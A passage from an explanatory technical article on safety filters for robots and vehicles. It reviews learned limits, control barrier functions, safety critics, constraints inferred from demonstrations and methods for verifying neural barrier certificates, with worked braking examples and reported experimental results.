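*WAtcher* (2026) reports a larger improvement on a real arm, with hazards such as a bottle in the arm's path and a cup near the edge of the table. A hazard occurred in 43 of 60 runs without the learned guard and in 6 of 60 with it. The guard raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs without a hazard, and completed tasks rose from 18 to 44, so it did more than stop the arm. With a simpler check based on depth, 19 hazards still occurred and there were 9 false alarms. Because the developers had adapted the guard using staged hazards, these runs are weaker evidence about other kinds of hazard.

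A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one kind of hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares learned filters that each accept about 2% of hazardous actions overall. If a filter's compressed representation of the scene leaves out an obstacle, the filter can still meet the 2% target while accepting a much larger share of the actions that are hazardous because of that obstacle.

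### What a simplified model costs

Even when equations exist, they may be too complicated to use. Engineers then simplify the model, which can introduce errors. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a point that moves along a line. Its acceleration can't exceed 1 in either direction, and it must stay between −1 and 1, although the reward is highest at −2 and 2. The paper compares a learned limit with barrier functions derived from two models, an exact one and one that assumes the point can change its speed instantly.

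The exact barrier kept every run safe where safety was possible, with a total reward of −219.4. The learned limit also kept every run safe, with a reward of −220.6. The simplified barrier reached 99.95% safety only at a very cautious setting, which lowered its reward to −241.4. At a bolder setting, none of its runs were safe. A learned limit can therefore outperform one derived from a model with important errors, but here it had no advantage over one derived from a correct model.

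For a humanoid robot with 29 joints, an exact derivation isn't practical. Zhang and colleagues simulated 4,096 walks in which the robot had to keep every part of its body out of areas that represented people. The simplified barrier treated the robot's base as a point whose velocity could change at once:

| Filter | Safe runs | Reward, as a share of the unfiltered reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 100% |
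| Simplified barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 90% |
| Simplified barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 97% |
| Learned limit | 99.95% | 97% |

The learned limit preserved more of the reward than the simplified barrier at equal safety, and at equal reward it led to about 2 unsafe runs, compared with about 12 for the barrier. This advantage is real but small, and it may not be due entirely to the learned limit. Zhang and colleagues trained the walking policy together with the learned filter, so the policy could adapt to it, whereas they added the barrier to a finished policy. They also ran the learned filter on a real humanoid but gave no failure rates for those runs.

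A derived limit can also be needlessly strict even when its model is right. *Model Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers* (Squires, Konda and colleagues, 2021) examines barrier functions for two aircraft that must not collide. An engineer can build one by choosing an escape manoeuvre and classifying a state as safe if the aircraft would stay far enough apart while both followed that manoeuvre for ever. The resulting proof of safety is valid, but which states count as safe depends heavily on the manoeuvre.

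If the manoeuvre is to fly straight ahead, two aircraft pointing at each other count as unsafe at any distance, even 100 km. If it is a constant turn, two aircraft that would have passed well clear of each other may have to make a large detour. In a simulation by Squires and colleagues, the detour brought the aircraft much closer together than their original courses would have, to just outside the minimum separation.

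These examples are evidence against two particular manoeuvres more than against derivation in general. At constant speed and altitude, the problem has only three variables: the relative position in two dimensions and the relative heading. That is few enough to compute the largest safe set on a Hamilton-Jacobi grid, without choosing a manoeuvre. The objection to derivation is stronger for a realistic aircraft model, which has so many more variables that an engineer may only be able to analyse a hand-picked manoeuvre.

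Squires and colleagues instead fitted the barrier function h to simulated flights. They started the aircraft in random positions and recorded the smallest separation in each flight. They then trained a network to predict this separation from the starting state, and used its prediction as h. Next, they flew the aircraft with a filter based on this h, which avoided collisions from more starting states, and fitted a new h to those flights. They proved that repeating this procedure never shrinks the safe set if the network fits the data perfectly.

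No network predicts without error, so the strict guarantee is lost. To allow for errors, an engineer can subtract a few standard deviations from the prediction, which makes the limit more cautious. Over five rounds of fitting, aircraft that started in states the limit classified as safe came within 25 m of each other in 0.2% to 0.5% of flights, compared with about 9% without the filter.

### Training a safety critic

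Squires and colleagues' network predicts a distance, but a safety critic more often predicts the failure itself. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained one for a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. A robot's fall often begins several steps earlier, for example when a foot scuffs the ground, so the critic has to look ahead. After each run, the training program labels the recorded states without anyone having to explain why the robot fell: y = 1 if it stayed up for the next H steps and y = 0 if it fell within them.

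The critic returns a score h, which a standard formula converts into a probability p that the robot will stay up. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

L = −average of w·[ y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p) ]

If the robot fell, the term in brackets contributes a loss of 2.3 when the critic had predicted a 90% chance of staying up, but only 0.1 when it had predicted a 10% chance. The weight w is 1 for states that were not followed by a fall and 0.95ⁿ for a state n steps before one, so a state 20 steps before a fall has a weight of 0.36. Earlier states count less because it is less certain that the robot was already in danger.

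Ju and colleagues add a second term to make the score behave like a barrier function. For states labelled safe, it penalises the network whenever the score breaks the condition

h(next state) − h(present state) ≥ −0.5·(h(present state) − 0.5)

This is a version of dh/dt ≥ −αh for a controller that acts at intervals, with a margin of 0.5. A score of 2.5 may fall by at most 1.0 in one step, and a score of 0.5 must not fall. For states labelled unsafe, a similar term pushes the score down. Smaller penalties discourage sharp changes in the score when the state barely changes.

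A single network can make confident but wrong predictions about situations that were rare in its training data. Ju and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of five networks from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data is scarce. For a cautious estimate, the system averages the lowest two of the five predictions, the most pessimistic 40%.

The filter needs to know how a change in the action would change the score. In the main version of the method, the critic takes both the state and the action as inputs, so the program can calculate this directly from the network. Let g be the direction in which changing the action raises the score fastest, u₀ the proposed action, and c the level that g·u must reach to meet the barrier condition. The filter then outputs

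u = u₀ + g·max(0, c − g·u₀) / (‖g‖² + σ²/λ)

If the proposed action meets the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter moves it in the direction g. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall, each additional 1 m/s² of braking raises the score by 0.5, and the proposed action falls short by 1. The filter then adds about 2 m/s² of braking. A single formula gives this correction, so the robot doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

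The last term in the formula is questionable. The σ in it measures how much the five networks disagree, and a larger σ makes the correction smaller. The filter therefore intervenes less when the critic's estimate is less certain, which seems backwards for a safety device. But Ju and colleagues set λ to 1,000, so the effect is slight unless the action hardly changes the score.

They trained the robot on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground, with random errors in its actions or with shoves twice as strong as in training. Their method kept the robot up more often than an ordinary policy or one with a learned barrier function that looked only one step ahead. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. With a one-step horizon, the filter reacted too late, while with 50 steps it was too cautious and sometimes led to more falls. All the tests were in simulation.

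The critic missed fewer falls than SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, but raised more false alarms. On flat ground, it missed 8% of falls and SafeFall missed 17%; on uneven ground, the figures were 18% and 25%. It raised false alarms in 6% to 7% of safe runs, compared with 1% to 2% for SafeFall. On flat ground, it predicted falls about 0.6 seconds ahead, compared with 0.24 seconds for SafeFall. These numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the error rates for flat ground imply an accuracy above 90%, but the paper reports 62%.

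Ju and colleagues also tested a critic that takes only the state and uses the simulator's nominal model to predict the effect of each action. On uneven ground with strong shoves, this model sometimes predicted a sharp drop in safety that didn't happen, and the filter made unnecessary corrections. This supports the argument that a nominal model can mislead a filter. However, the version with the model did better than the one without it when errors in the actions were large and frequent.

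A critic can also do without a fixed horizon. Zhang and colleagues' critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action a in state s, assuming the best possible actions afterwards:

Q(s, a) = max{ harm(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

This is the reachability calculation with the signs reversed, since harm is positive when the robot breaks the rule. The program learns Q from recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state s′, instead of filling in a grid. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a practical estimate of safety, not a formal certificate. The estimate also depends on having records of attempts to escape danger, so they sometimes let a backup controller drive during training. When they left these runs out of the experiment with the moving point, average safety fell from 100% to 84%.

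### From a value function to a barrier function

Most reinforcement learning algorithms already learn a value function, the expected sum of future rewards. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, showed that with the right reward this function can serve as a safety limit. The machine receives a reward of 1 for every step without failure, and the run ends when it fails. With a discount factor γ, a state from which it can stay safe for ever has the value

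1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If failure is unavoidable within k steps, a state's value is at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, every safe state has a value of 100. At ten decisions a second, the doomed vehicle 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s has 23 steps left, so its value is about 21. An engineer can set a threshold R between the values of the doomed states and those of the safe ones, and h = V − R is then a barrier function. Tan and colleagues used R = 50, which works for γ = 0.99 as long as no doomed state lasts more than 68 steps.

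They also proved that if no doomed state lasts more than 23 steps, the learned values of V can be wrong by as much as 39 and still give a valid barrier function with a suitable threshold. However, this error bound has to hold at every state. A network may be accurate to within 1 at almost every state and still assign a value of 90 to a doomed one, and checking a finite number of sampled states can't rule that out.

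In a test with CartPole, a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, ordinary training produced a controller that scored 493 out of 500. Yet its value function met the conditions for a barrier function in only 48% of sampled states, so a high task score did not indicate a good limit. Tan and colleagues improved the function by restricting its output to the possible range and training it directly on states in which failure had occurred. When they used it to filter random actions, even the best version did not keep every run safe.

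Learning such a limit from scratch usually takes many failures, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on an expensive machine. Existing records can be used instead of new runs, and Tan and colleagues also learned limits this way for three simulated walking and hopping robots. They again tested the limits on random actions. Records of random behaviour gave the best limit for two of the three robots, ahead of records from an expert controller. An expert controller rarely comes close to failure, so its records contain little about the edge of the safe region.

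### Limits inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes engineers have only records of expert behaviour. A company may have recorded thousands of hours of careful driving with no crashes, for example. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer the drivers' unstated rules from what they avoided. If a shortcut would have saved time and no driver took it, one of those rules probably forbade it.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) examines an algorithm that alternates between two stages. It first trains a policy to do the task as well as possible within the current limit, which at the start forbids nothing. It then looks for states that this policy visits and the experts do not, and tightens the limit to exclude them. Repeating this over many tasks separates dangerous states from those that were merely out of the way in one task.

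Qadri and colleagues show that the algorithm generally recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the hazard itself, such as the position of a tree. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube. It depends on how the demonstrators' machine moves as well as on where the tree is, so the inferred rule may not hold for every vehicle, as the method's users hope it will.

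Suppose one driver tries only to avoid hitting the wall, while another tries to avoid every state from which hitting the wall is inevitable. If both drive perfectly, they can choose from exactly the same routes, because anyone who enters such a state later hits the wall. We therefore can't tell from their records which rule each driver was following.

Qadri and colleagues then prove what the algorithm infers in an ideal case. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

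c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ is how often the learner, restricted by nothing, or the expert visits that state. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. The proof assumes that the expert visits every state that isn't doomed at least occasionally, so the infinite scores mark exactly the doomed states.

For the vehicle approaching the wall, the inferred limit will be d ≥ v²/8 if the demonstrators' brakes can decelerate it at 4 m/s², and d ≥ v²/12 if they can decelerate it at 6 m/s². The difference comes entirely from the brakes, although nobody measured them.

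Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car-like robot and a round obstacle. They trained an agile version and a sluggish one, whose ranges of speed adjustment and turning were less than half as large. The algorithm inferred a limit for each version from about 200 demonstrations, and the researchers compared it with a grid calculation of the states from which a collision was unavoidable. The agile robot's limit was close to the obstacle itself, while the sluggish robot's was clearly larger. Both resembled the calculated sets. The researchers suggest that earlier work overlooked the effect because it tended to use agile machines, for which the obstacle and the calculated set are nearly the same.

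The remaining errors came from places that few demonstrations had covered. This is also a problem in practice, because real drivers don't visit every safe state. If everyone in the records brakes early and stays at least 70 m away at 20 m/s, the inferred limit may be 70 m because it partly reflects their habits, even if the brakes could stop the car in a shorter distance.

The result mostly helps someone who wants to filter the actions of the same machine. A filter needs exactly the set of doomed states, and the algorithm approximates that set without a model, a grid or a description of the failure. The objection applies when the limit is used on another machine. An agile robot given the sluggish robot's limit would avoid states from which it could easily escape.

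Moving a limit from an agile machine to a sluggish one is riskier than Qadri and colleagues' analysis first suggests. They consider a policy that can learn to brake early because it learns to respect the inferred limit over whole runs. A filter that checks only the next action cannot learn to do this. If it allows a vehicle with weak brakes to come within 33.3 m of a wall at 20 m/s, the vehicle will hit the wall, because it needs 50 m to stop.

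Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from machines that move in different ways and keeping only the states that every inferred limit excludes. The result should be closer to the failure set itself. But an engineer would then have to work out the doomed states for the new machine, which again requires either a model or data.

Training one limit on several machines may reduce the problem. *CrossSafe* (2026) trained a learned filter on four of five types of robot arm at a time and tested it on the fifth. Some of what the filter learned evidently carried over to the unfamiliar arm, but not enough to rely on. The paper's main measure of unsafe behaviour fell on average from 64.1% without the filter to 49.8% with it. When the unfamiliar arm had seven joints and the other four types had six, it fell only from 66.0% to 60.4%.

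### Accuracy only where the policy needs it

Estimating the whole set of safe states and actions can take a lot of data, but Massiani, Heim and Trimpe argue that it is often unnecessary. If a limit only has to protect one policy, it does not have to be right about actions that the filter would never choose.

At 34 m and 20 m/s, for example, the safe action closest to coasting is braking at about 4 m/s². If the policy proposes coasting, a filter that makes the smallest correction will choose that braking as long as the limit permits it and forbids every fatal action at least as close to coasting. Massiani and colleagues proved that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the filter to behave as it would with the complete set of safe actions. The limit therefore has to forbid accelerating at 2 m/s², but it can permit accelerating at 5 m/s², because braking at 4 m/s² is closer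 to coasting. It can also wrongly forbid full braking without changing the filter's choice.

This also simplifies exploration. The machine can follow its policy and accept the filter's corrections, since it then gathers data where mistakes would matter. Massiani and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated hovership with one state variable and one action. They began with a small, cautious estimate of the safe set and updated it after each step, using a statistical method that predicts the safety of untried actions from similar ones. Each of the 20 runs lasted at most ten steps.

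The program collected 196 samples in all, and the hovership failed four times, the last time in the fifteenth run. The final controller kept the hovership safe from nearly every starting state where that was possible. Its actions differed from those of the best safe controller by 2% of the available range on average and by 10% at most, even though the learned set was 43% too small. The 2% and 10% figures compare actions, not performance at a task, and little can be inferred from a two-variable system about how many samples a walking robot would need. Still, the experiment clearly shows that a limit can be almost perfect for the policy it protects even when it is badly wrong overall.

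Massiani and colleagues then replaced the policy with one that chose its actions at random, which tries everything, so errors anywhere in the limit matter. After 197 samples, the learned set was only 9% too small. The first limit had needed far less of the safe set because its policy followed a narrow path, and it would have lost this advantage with a policy that went elsewhere.

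## The case for learning a limit and then proving it

Even the best of Tan and colleagues' learned limits did not keep every run safe, and checking more sampled states could not have guaranteed safety. People who hold the third position accept that training is a good way to find a limit, but they want a program to check the limit at every state in the region where the machine will operate. They accept any limit that passes, however it was found.

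Suppose training produces a candidate rule that the vehicle should keep at least 0.09v² from the wall. An engineer could also have derived this rule from the laws of motion or guessed it. In each case, the engineer must check that at every state on the edge of the limit, some action keeps the vehicle from crossing it.

The approach is most useful when engineers know a machine's equations but can't find a barrier function by hand. Sum-of-squares programming, an older technique, searches by computer for a polynomial barrier function, but it generally works only if the machine's equations are also polynomials. A neural network can represent many more shapes of barrier function, and it can be used when the equations contain sines or exponentials. Alessandro Abate at Oxford, Majid Zamani at the University of Colorado Boulder and Bai Xue at the Chinese Academy of Sciences all work on proving such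 networks correct, as does Matthias Althoff, who also works on derived limits.

### What the network has to satisfy

A neural barrier certificate is a network h that takes a state and returns one number. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, list three conditions that it must meet. If h is positive inside the limit, as before, they are:

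1. h < 0 at every failure state.
2. h ≥ 0 at every permitted starting state.
3. dh/dt > 0 at every state where h = 0.

Here dh/dt is ∇h(x)·f(x), where f again stands for the equations of motion. A machine that starts inside the limit would have to pass through h = 0 to reach a failure state, and the third condition makes that impossible.

In this form, f has no action in it, so the proof covers only one fixed controller. A limit for use in a safety filter needs a different third condition, which Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verify:

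max over u of [ ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ] + αh(x) ≥ 0 at every state where h ≥ 0

This is the barrier condition used for derived limits, with a network in place of the formula, and it doesn't depend on the controller.

### The loop between training and checking

Most methods alternate between training and verification:

1. Engineers choose the region that the proof should cover, the failure set, the starting states and a model f.
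2. A program samples states from the region and trains the network, with a penalty for each sampled state that breaks a condition.
3. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
4. If the verifier proves that there is no such state, the network is a certificate. If it finds one, the program adds this counterexample to the training data and goes back to step 2.

The vehicle makes a simple example if the candidate is h = d − kv², with k as the only number to learn. Under full braking at 6 m/s²,

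dh/dt = −v + 12kv = (12k − 1)·v

Suppose the first round of training gives k = 0.07. The verifier could return the state 28 m and 20 m/s, which is on the edge of the limit because 0.07 × 20² = 28. In that state, h falls at 3.2 m/s even under full braking, so the vehicle crosses the edge. With this state added to the training data, the next round might give k = 0.09. Under full braking, h then changes at a rate of 0.08v on the edge, which isn't negative at any speed, so the limit passes. It requires 36 m at 20 m/s, although 33.3 m would be enough. The check establishes only that a limit is safe, so a larger k would also have passed.

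A line of algebra is not enough to verify a network with thousands of weights, and verification becomes the step that takes the most computation. Many tools pass the conditions to a solver such as dReal, a general program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. If dReal reports that no state violates the conditions, that is a proof, but a reported violation may only reflect the solver's numerical tolerance.

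The loop may also never finish, because the network may be too simple to represent any valid certificate or the verifier may run out of time. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested FOSSIL, a tool that uses this loop, on a linear system with eight variables. It took about 17 rounds on average, each with up to 1,000 training passes, and succeeded from only eight of ten random starting networks.

### Enclosing a network's output over a set of states

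Bound propagation avoids the general solver by doing the calculation for a whole set of states at once. The set might be a box containing every state with a distance between 40 and 41 m and a speed between 19 and 20 m/s. A program passes the box through the network layer by layer and computes lower and upper bounds on the output. If the lower bound on h is positive, h is positive at every state in the box.

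The simplest version keeps an interval for each unit of the network. Consider a tiny network with the output

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

where ReLU(y) is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. For x between 0 and 1, the output is always exactly 1. Interval arithmetic puts the first term between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it puts the difference between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same x.

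Linear bound propagation keeps each unit between two linear functions of the input instead. In this example the two terms are x + 1 and x, their difference is exactly 1, and nothing is lost. Some looseness comes back when the input y of a ReLU unit can have either sign. If y lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the bounds are

0 ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u·(y − l)/(u − l)

For y between −1 and 1, the upper bound is 0.5 at y = 0, where the true value is 0. If the program splits the box at y = 0, the bound becomes exact on both halves.

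The condition on dh/dt is harder, since it multiplies the gradient of the network by the machine's equations of motion. Vertovec and colleagues extended linear bounds to the gradient and enclosed the equations of motion between linear functions with a guaranteed error. To bound a product of two uncertain quantities p and q, they use the fact that (p − p_min)·(q − q_min) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives

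pq ≥ p_min·q + q_min·p − p_min·q_min

and the right-hand side is linear in p and q.

Their verifier divides the region into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. If the bounds show that the conditions hold throughout a triangle, the verifier is done with that triangle. If they show that a condition fails at some state, that state is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier cuts the triangle across its longest edge and checks both halves. It makes most of its cuts where h or the barrier condition is close to zero.

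All six networks tested passed the check across the whole region. One was a limit for a pole balanced on a moving cart, a system with four state variables, and the proof covered poles up to 30° from upright. The proofs took from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes on an old desktop computer. On two of these networks, dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the new method, and dReal timed out on two others.

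The largest network had 512 hidden units and took 145 seconds, with about 9,000 triangles. The slowest had 128 hidden units but needed three million triangles. In these tests, the number of pieces the region was divided into affected the time more than the size of the network did, and that number tends to grow quickly with the number of state variables. The same growth limits Hamilton-Jacobi grids. Bound propagation reduces the problem because large parts of the region can stay coarse, but it doesn't remove it.

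### Why ReLU networks need a different check

Vertovec and colleagues ran their experiments on networks with smooth units. Many certificates instead use ReLU units, whose slope is 0 for negative inputs, 1 for positive inputs and undefined at zero. A ReLU network is therefore made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and the edge of its safe set is made of straight segments, or flat faces in higher dimensions, that meet at corners. At a corner, ∇h doesn't exist, so ∇h·f is undefined.

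Some verifiers get around this by assigning a slope at zero. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that the theorem behind the usual test requires a continuous gradient, which no assigned value can provide. A verifier can instead allow for every slope between 0 and 1, as the ReLU version of Vertovec and colleagues' method does. This covers both sides of the kink, but the verifier may fail to confirm a valid certificate.

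Ren and colleagues found an exact condition. Let wᵢ be the gradient on the flat piece i. The machine stays in the safe set if and only if

wᵢ·f(x) ≥ 0

at every edge state x in piece i, including the corners, for every piece along which the edge runs. At a corner, the motion must not cross any of the faces that meet there. This is necessary because f changes continuously: if the motion crossed one face at the corner, it would also cross that face at points nearby.

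Because the condition is exact, a violation proves that the certificate is false. Earlier methods for ReLU certificates could not prove this. When they failed to confirm a certificate, engineers could not tell whether the problem was in the certificate or the verifier.

The algorithm finds one point on the edge by repeatedly halving a line between a safe and an unsafe state. It then moves from each flat piece of the edge to its neighbours until it has followed it all. An earlier exact method also had to examine every combination of pieces that meet at a point. If ten pieces meet, there are 1,023 combinations, whereas the new method checks at most ten pieces.

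Ren and colleagues tested 24 candidate networks on systems with two to six variables. They proved 17 correct and 7 false. The earlier method confirmed five, all for the system with two variables, and otherwise returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. The seven false networks are good evidence for proving a limit after learning it, since an engineer who trusted training alone would have relied on limits that didn't hold.

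The running times are less encouraging, ranging from 4 seconds for two variables and 32 units to 8.6 hours for six variables and only 24 units. For a linear system with four variables, enlarging a single layer from 16 to 32 to 48 units raised the time from 10 seconds to 88 seconds to 2.8 hours. A certificate can be much smaller than the controller it protects, but networks of this size can represent only fairly simple limits.

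### Training that ends in a proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues removed the separate verifier by putting guaranteed bounds into the training loss:

loss = max(0, ε + highest h over the failure set)
  + max(0, −lowest h over the starting set)
  + sum over all pieces of the edge of max(0, ε − lowest dh/dt on the piece)

Here ε is a small positive number, and "highest" and "lowest" are bounds that hold over the whole set. A loss of zero therefore means that all states meet the conditions, not just the sampled ones as in ordinary training, so training can stop and the network is already a certificate.

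Computing the last term requires an enclosure of the edge, which moves whenever training changes the weights. So at each step, the program splits the region again and discards every part where its bounds rule out h = 0. It describes the remaining pieces with zonotopes, shapes with parallel opposite faces that can fit a slanted set more closely than a box can.

The method succeeded from all ten random starting networks on each of 13 test systems, which had two to nine variables. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL was faster on four of the systems, and the comparison depended heavily on the equations:

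| System | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | FOSSIL's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 100% |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s | 70% |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 80% |
| Non-polynomial | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 100% |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 100% |

The perfect success rate also depended on choosing suitable settings for each system. In further tests on the exponential system, a network with a single linear layer never reached zero loss, and neither did larger networks when the program split the region too coarsely. On a four-variable linear system, the single-layer network always worked and deeper networks often failed. An engineer with a new machine doesn't know the right settings in advance, and a loss that stays above zero doesn't show whether the machine is unsafe or the settings are wrong.

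None of the 13 systems includes an action for a controller to choose. The experiments therefore show that proofs for fixed controllers can be quick, perhaps quick enough to repeat after each round of further training. They provide less evidence about limits meant to outlast the controller.

### When more always means more

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds. They could do this because they considered only monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input now never lowers any state variable later. Road traffic can behave like this, since extra cars on one stretch don't lead to fewer cars elsewhere.

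The failure set must also be upper-closed, meaning that if a state is a failure, so is every state with higher values. Congestion fits. If engineers record closeness to the wall instead of distance, the vehicle under full braking fits too, because starting closer or faster never leaves it further away or slower. A pole that must not fall to either side doesn't fit, because its failures lie at both ends of the range of angles.

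Under these two assumptions, Alavi and colleagues proved that a system is safe exactly when it has a certificate N that is itself monotone. In their notation, low values of N are safe. An engineer divides the state space into boxes and chooses thresholds γ ≤ δ < η, and the program then checks only corners:

1. N ≤ γ at the top corner of every box that contains starting states.
2. N ≥ η at the bottom corner of every box that contains failure states.
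3. For every box, if N ≤ δ at the bottom corner, then N ≤ δ at the state that follows the top corner.

If N exceeds δ at the bottom corner of a box, it exceeds δ throughout, so the machine never enters the box. Otherwise, one simulated step from the top corner gives an upper bound, in every variable, on the state that follows any point in the box.

With few or large boxes, the third check may fail even for a safe system. In an example with two stretches of road, four boxes were not enough, and the program needed 103,000. Alternatively, the program can follow the system for K steps before requiring N to be low again. It did this for 1,000 stretches of road, each of which had to stay below a critical density. It followed the traffic for 50,000 steps, used 151,001 simulator queries and finished in about nine minutes.

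FOSSIL and a method based on dense sampling both certified a population model with two species, but neither finished within 12 hours with three. The monotone method certified one with 100 species in ten seconds. This comparison mainly shows the value of assuming monotonicity, since the other methods didn't use that assumption. The number of variables is also only a rough guide to difficulty, because FOSSIL had certified a nine-variable system in under two seconds in Kranzlmüller and colleagues' tests.

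Even with the assumption, two other designs of monotone network failed to certify the 1,000-stretch road or a 2,000-species population within 12 hours, and the theory does not guarantee that training will reach zero loss. The oscillator result concerns one controller, trained together with its certificate. That controller could act on every oscillator directly, whereas most robots have far fewer motors than state variables.

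Alavi and colleagues point out that engineers can embed any system in a larger monotone one. But the larger system can behave in ways the original doesn't, so the proof may fail for a machine that is safe. Their main experiments all used systems that were already monotone. For a walking robot or a car that steers, the relevant results are still those for fewer than ten variables.

### Certificates fitted to expert data

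A certificate can also be learned from demonstrations. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known and that an expert has recorded the states and actions of safe trajectories. They require the barrier function h to be positive at recorded states well inside the region the expert covered, and negative at artificial points in a thin layer around it, so the expert never has to fail. The barrier condition requires some safe action in each state, and the recorded actions simplify it by supplying one.

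To extend the conditions from the recorded states to all others, they use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a function can change. Let

q(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x, u) + αh(x)

where u is the expert's action at the nearest recorded state. Suppose that q is at least γ at every recorded state, that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that every state in the region is within ε of a recorded one. Then

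q(x) ≥ γ − L·ε

throughout the region, so the barrier condition holds everywhere if ε ≤ γ/L. In an example with two variables, γ was 0.01 and ε about 0.017, so the proof required L to be no more than 0.6.

Robey and colleagues report that this example met all the conditions of their theorem. However, they calculated L from the gradient at each recorded state, and the function may be steeper nearby. The result is strong numerical evidence, but a strict proof would need a bound that holds over the whole neighbourhood.

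The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. If covering the region takes 60 points along each axis, two variables need 3,600 points and six need 47 billion. Experts reduce the number by staying in a small part of the state space, but it still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Robey and colleagues studied a six-variable problem in which two aircraft had to avoid each other. They trained one network on flights by an automatic controller and another on flights by people playing a browser game. In the simulated test, both networks kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tried. The researchers didn't check the theorem's conditions for this problem, so the two limits are estimated, not proved.

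### A proof about a learned model

Every proof so far has needed the machine's equations or a simulator that stands in for them. Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, address the case where engineers have neither. Their system, VELM, learns the equations as well:

1. The machine runs with a random policy and records transitions.
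2. A program searches for a formula f, built from arithmetic, sines and cosines, that predicts the next state.
3. VELM takes the largest error of f on the recorded transitions as a bound ε, and assumes that the true next state is always within ε of the prediction.
4. It trains a neural policy on the learned model.
5. It fits a simpler controller to that policy, linear in the state but with different coefficients at each time step, and calculates every state that this controller could reach during the task. It adjusts the controller until all of those states are safe.
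6. The machine runs the neural policy behind a filter. If an action could lead outside the verified states, the filter substitutes an action from the simpler controller. VELM adds the new transitions to its records and returns to step 2.

Wang and Zhu use formulas because errors accumulate quickly when a program uses a neural network model to calculate reachable states. A formula is also easy to inspect. For the pole on a cart, the formula VELM learned adds 0.02 times the cart's speed to its position at each step, which is correct if a step lasts 0.02 seconds. Other terms are less exact. With the rounded coefficients that Wang and Zhu print, the formula predicts that a perfectly balanced pole will start to tip.

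They report far fewer safety violations during training than with earlier methods. But the proof in step 5 is about the learned model, so even a correct proof may not hold for the real system if the model is wrong. Suppose every recorded run of the braking vehicle took place on a dry road, and the program learned a deceleration of 6 m/s² with an error of at most 0.3. A verifier can then prove that 35.1 m is enough to stop from 20 m/s, because the worst case in the model is 5.7 m/s². If rain reduces the available deceleration to 4 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking 35.1 m from the wall hits it at about 11 m/s.

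The error bound can also fail in familiar conditions. If n recorded errors and the next one all come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one is the largest so far is at most 1/(n + 1). With 10,000 transitions, that is about one in 10,000 at each step. A machine that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so its error could exceed the bound three or four times an hour. The true rate may be higher, because the program measured the error on the same transitions it used to fit f, and because each new policy takes the machine to new states. Most of these larger errors would be harmless, but the proof no longer covers what happens after them.

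Wang and Zhu acknowledge much of this. They claim only that, with enough data, the model contains the real behaviour with high probability. Their definition of safe exploration exempts the first policy, which runs without a filter. VELM also recalculates the model and the filter as data arrives, so an error that the machine survives can lead to a better bound.

The objection applies beyond VELM. Alavi and colleagues' proofs are only as good as their simulator, and Vertovec and colleagues' are only as good as the equations they start from. Verification covers all the states in the model, not just those a program sampled, which is an advantage over a safety critic. But the model can still differ from the machine as much as it could for a derived limit. The third position has little to offer yet for the arm lifting a bag of sweets, because nobody has a trustworthy model to verify against. Where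 a model does exist, engineers can compare its predictions with what the machine does while it runs, but the proof can't establish whether the two will agree.

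## Can the model behind a derived limit be trusted?

A vehicle is 40 m from a wall at 20 m/s, and its filter uses the limit v²/(2a) with a = 6 m/s². This gives a stopping distance of 33.3 m, which leaves 6.7 m to spare. But the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², so it actually needs 50 m. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the wall at √(20² − 2·4·40), or about 9 m/s. In practice it would hit the wall faster, because the filter would let it coast until the calculated margin ran out. The proof behind the limit is still correct, but it applies only to a vehicle that can brake at 6 m/s².

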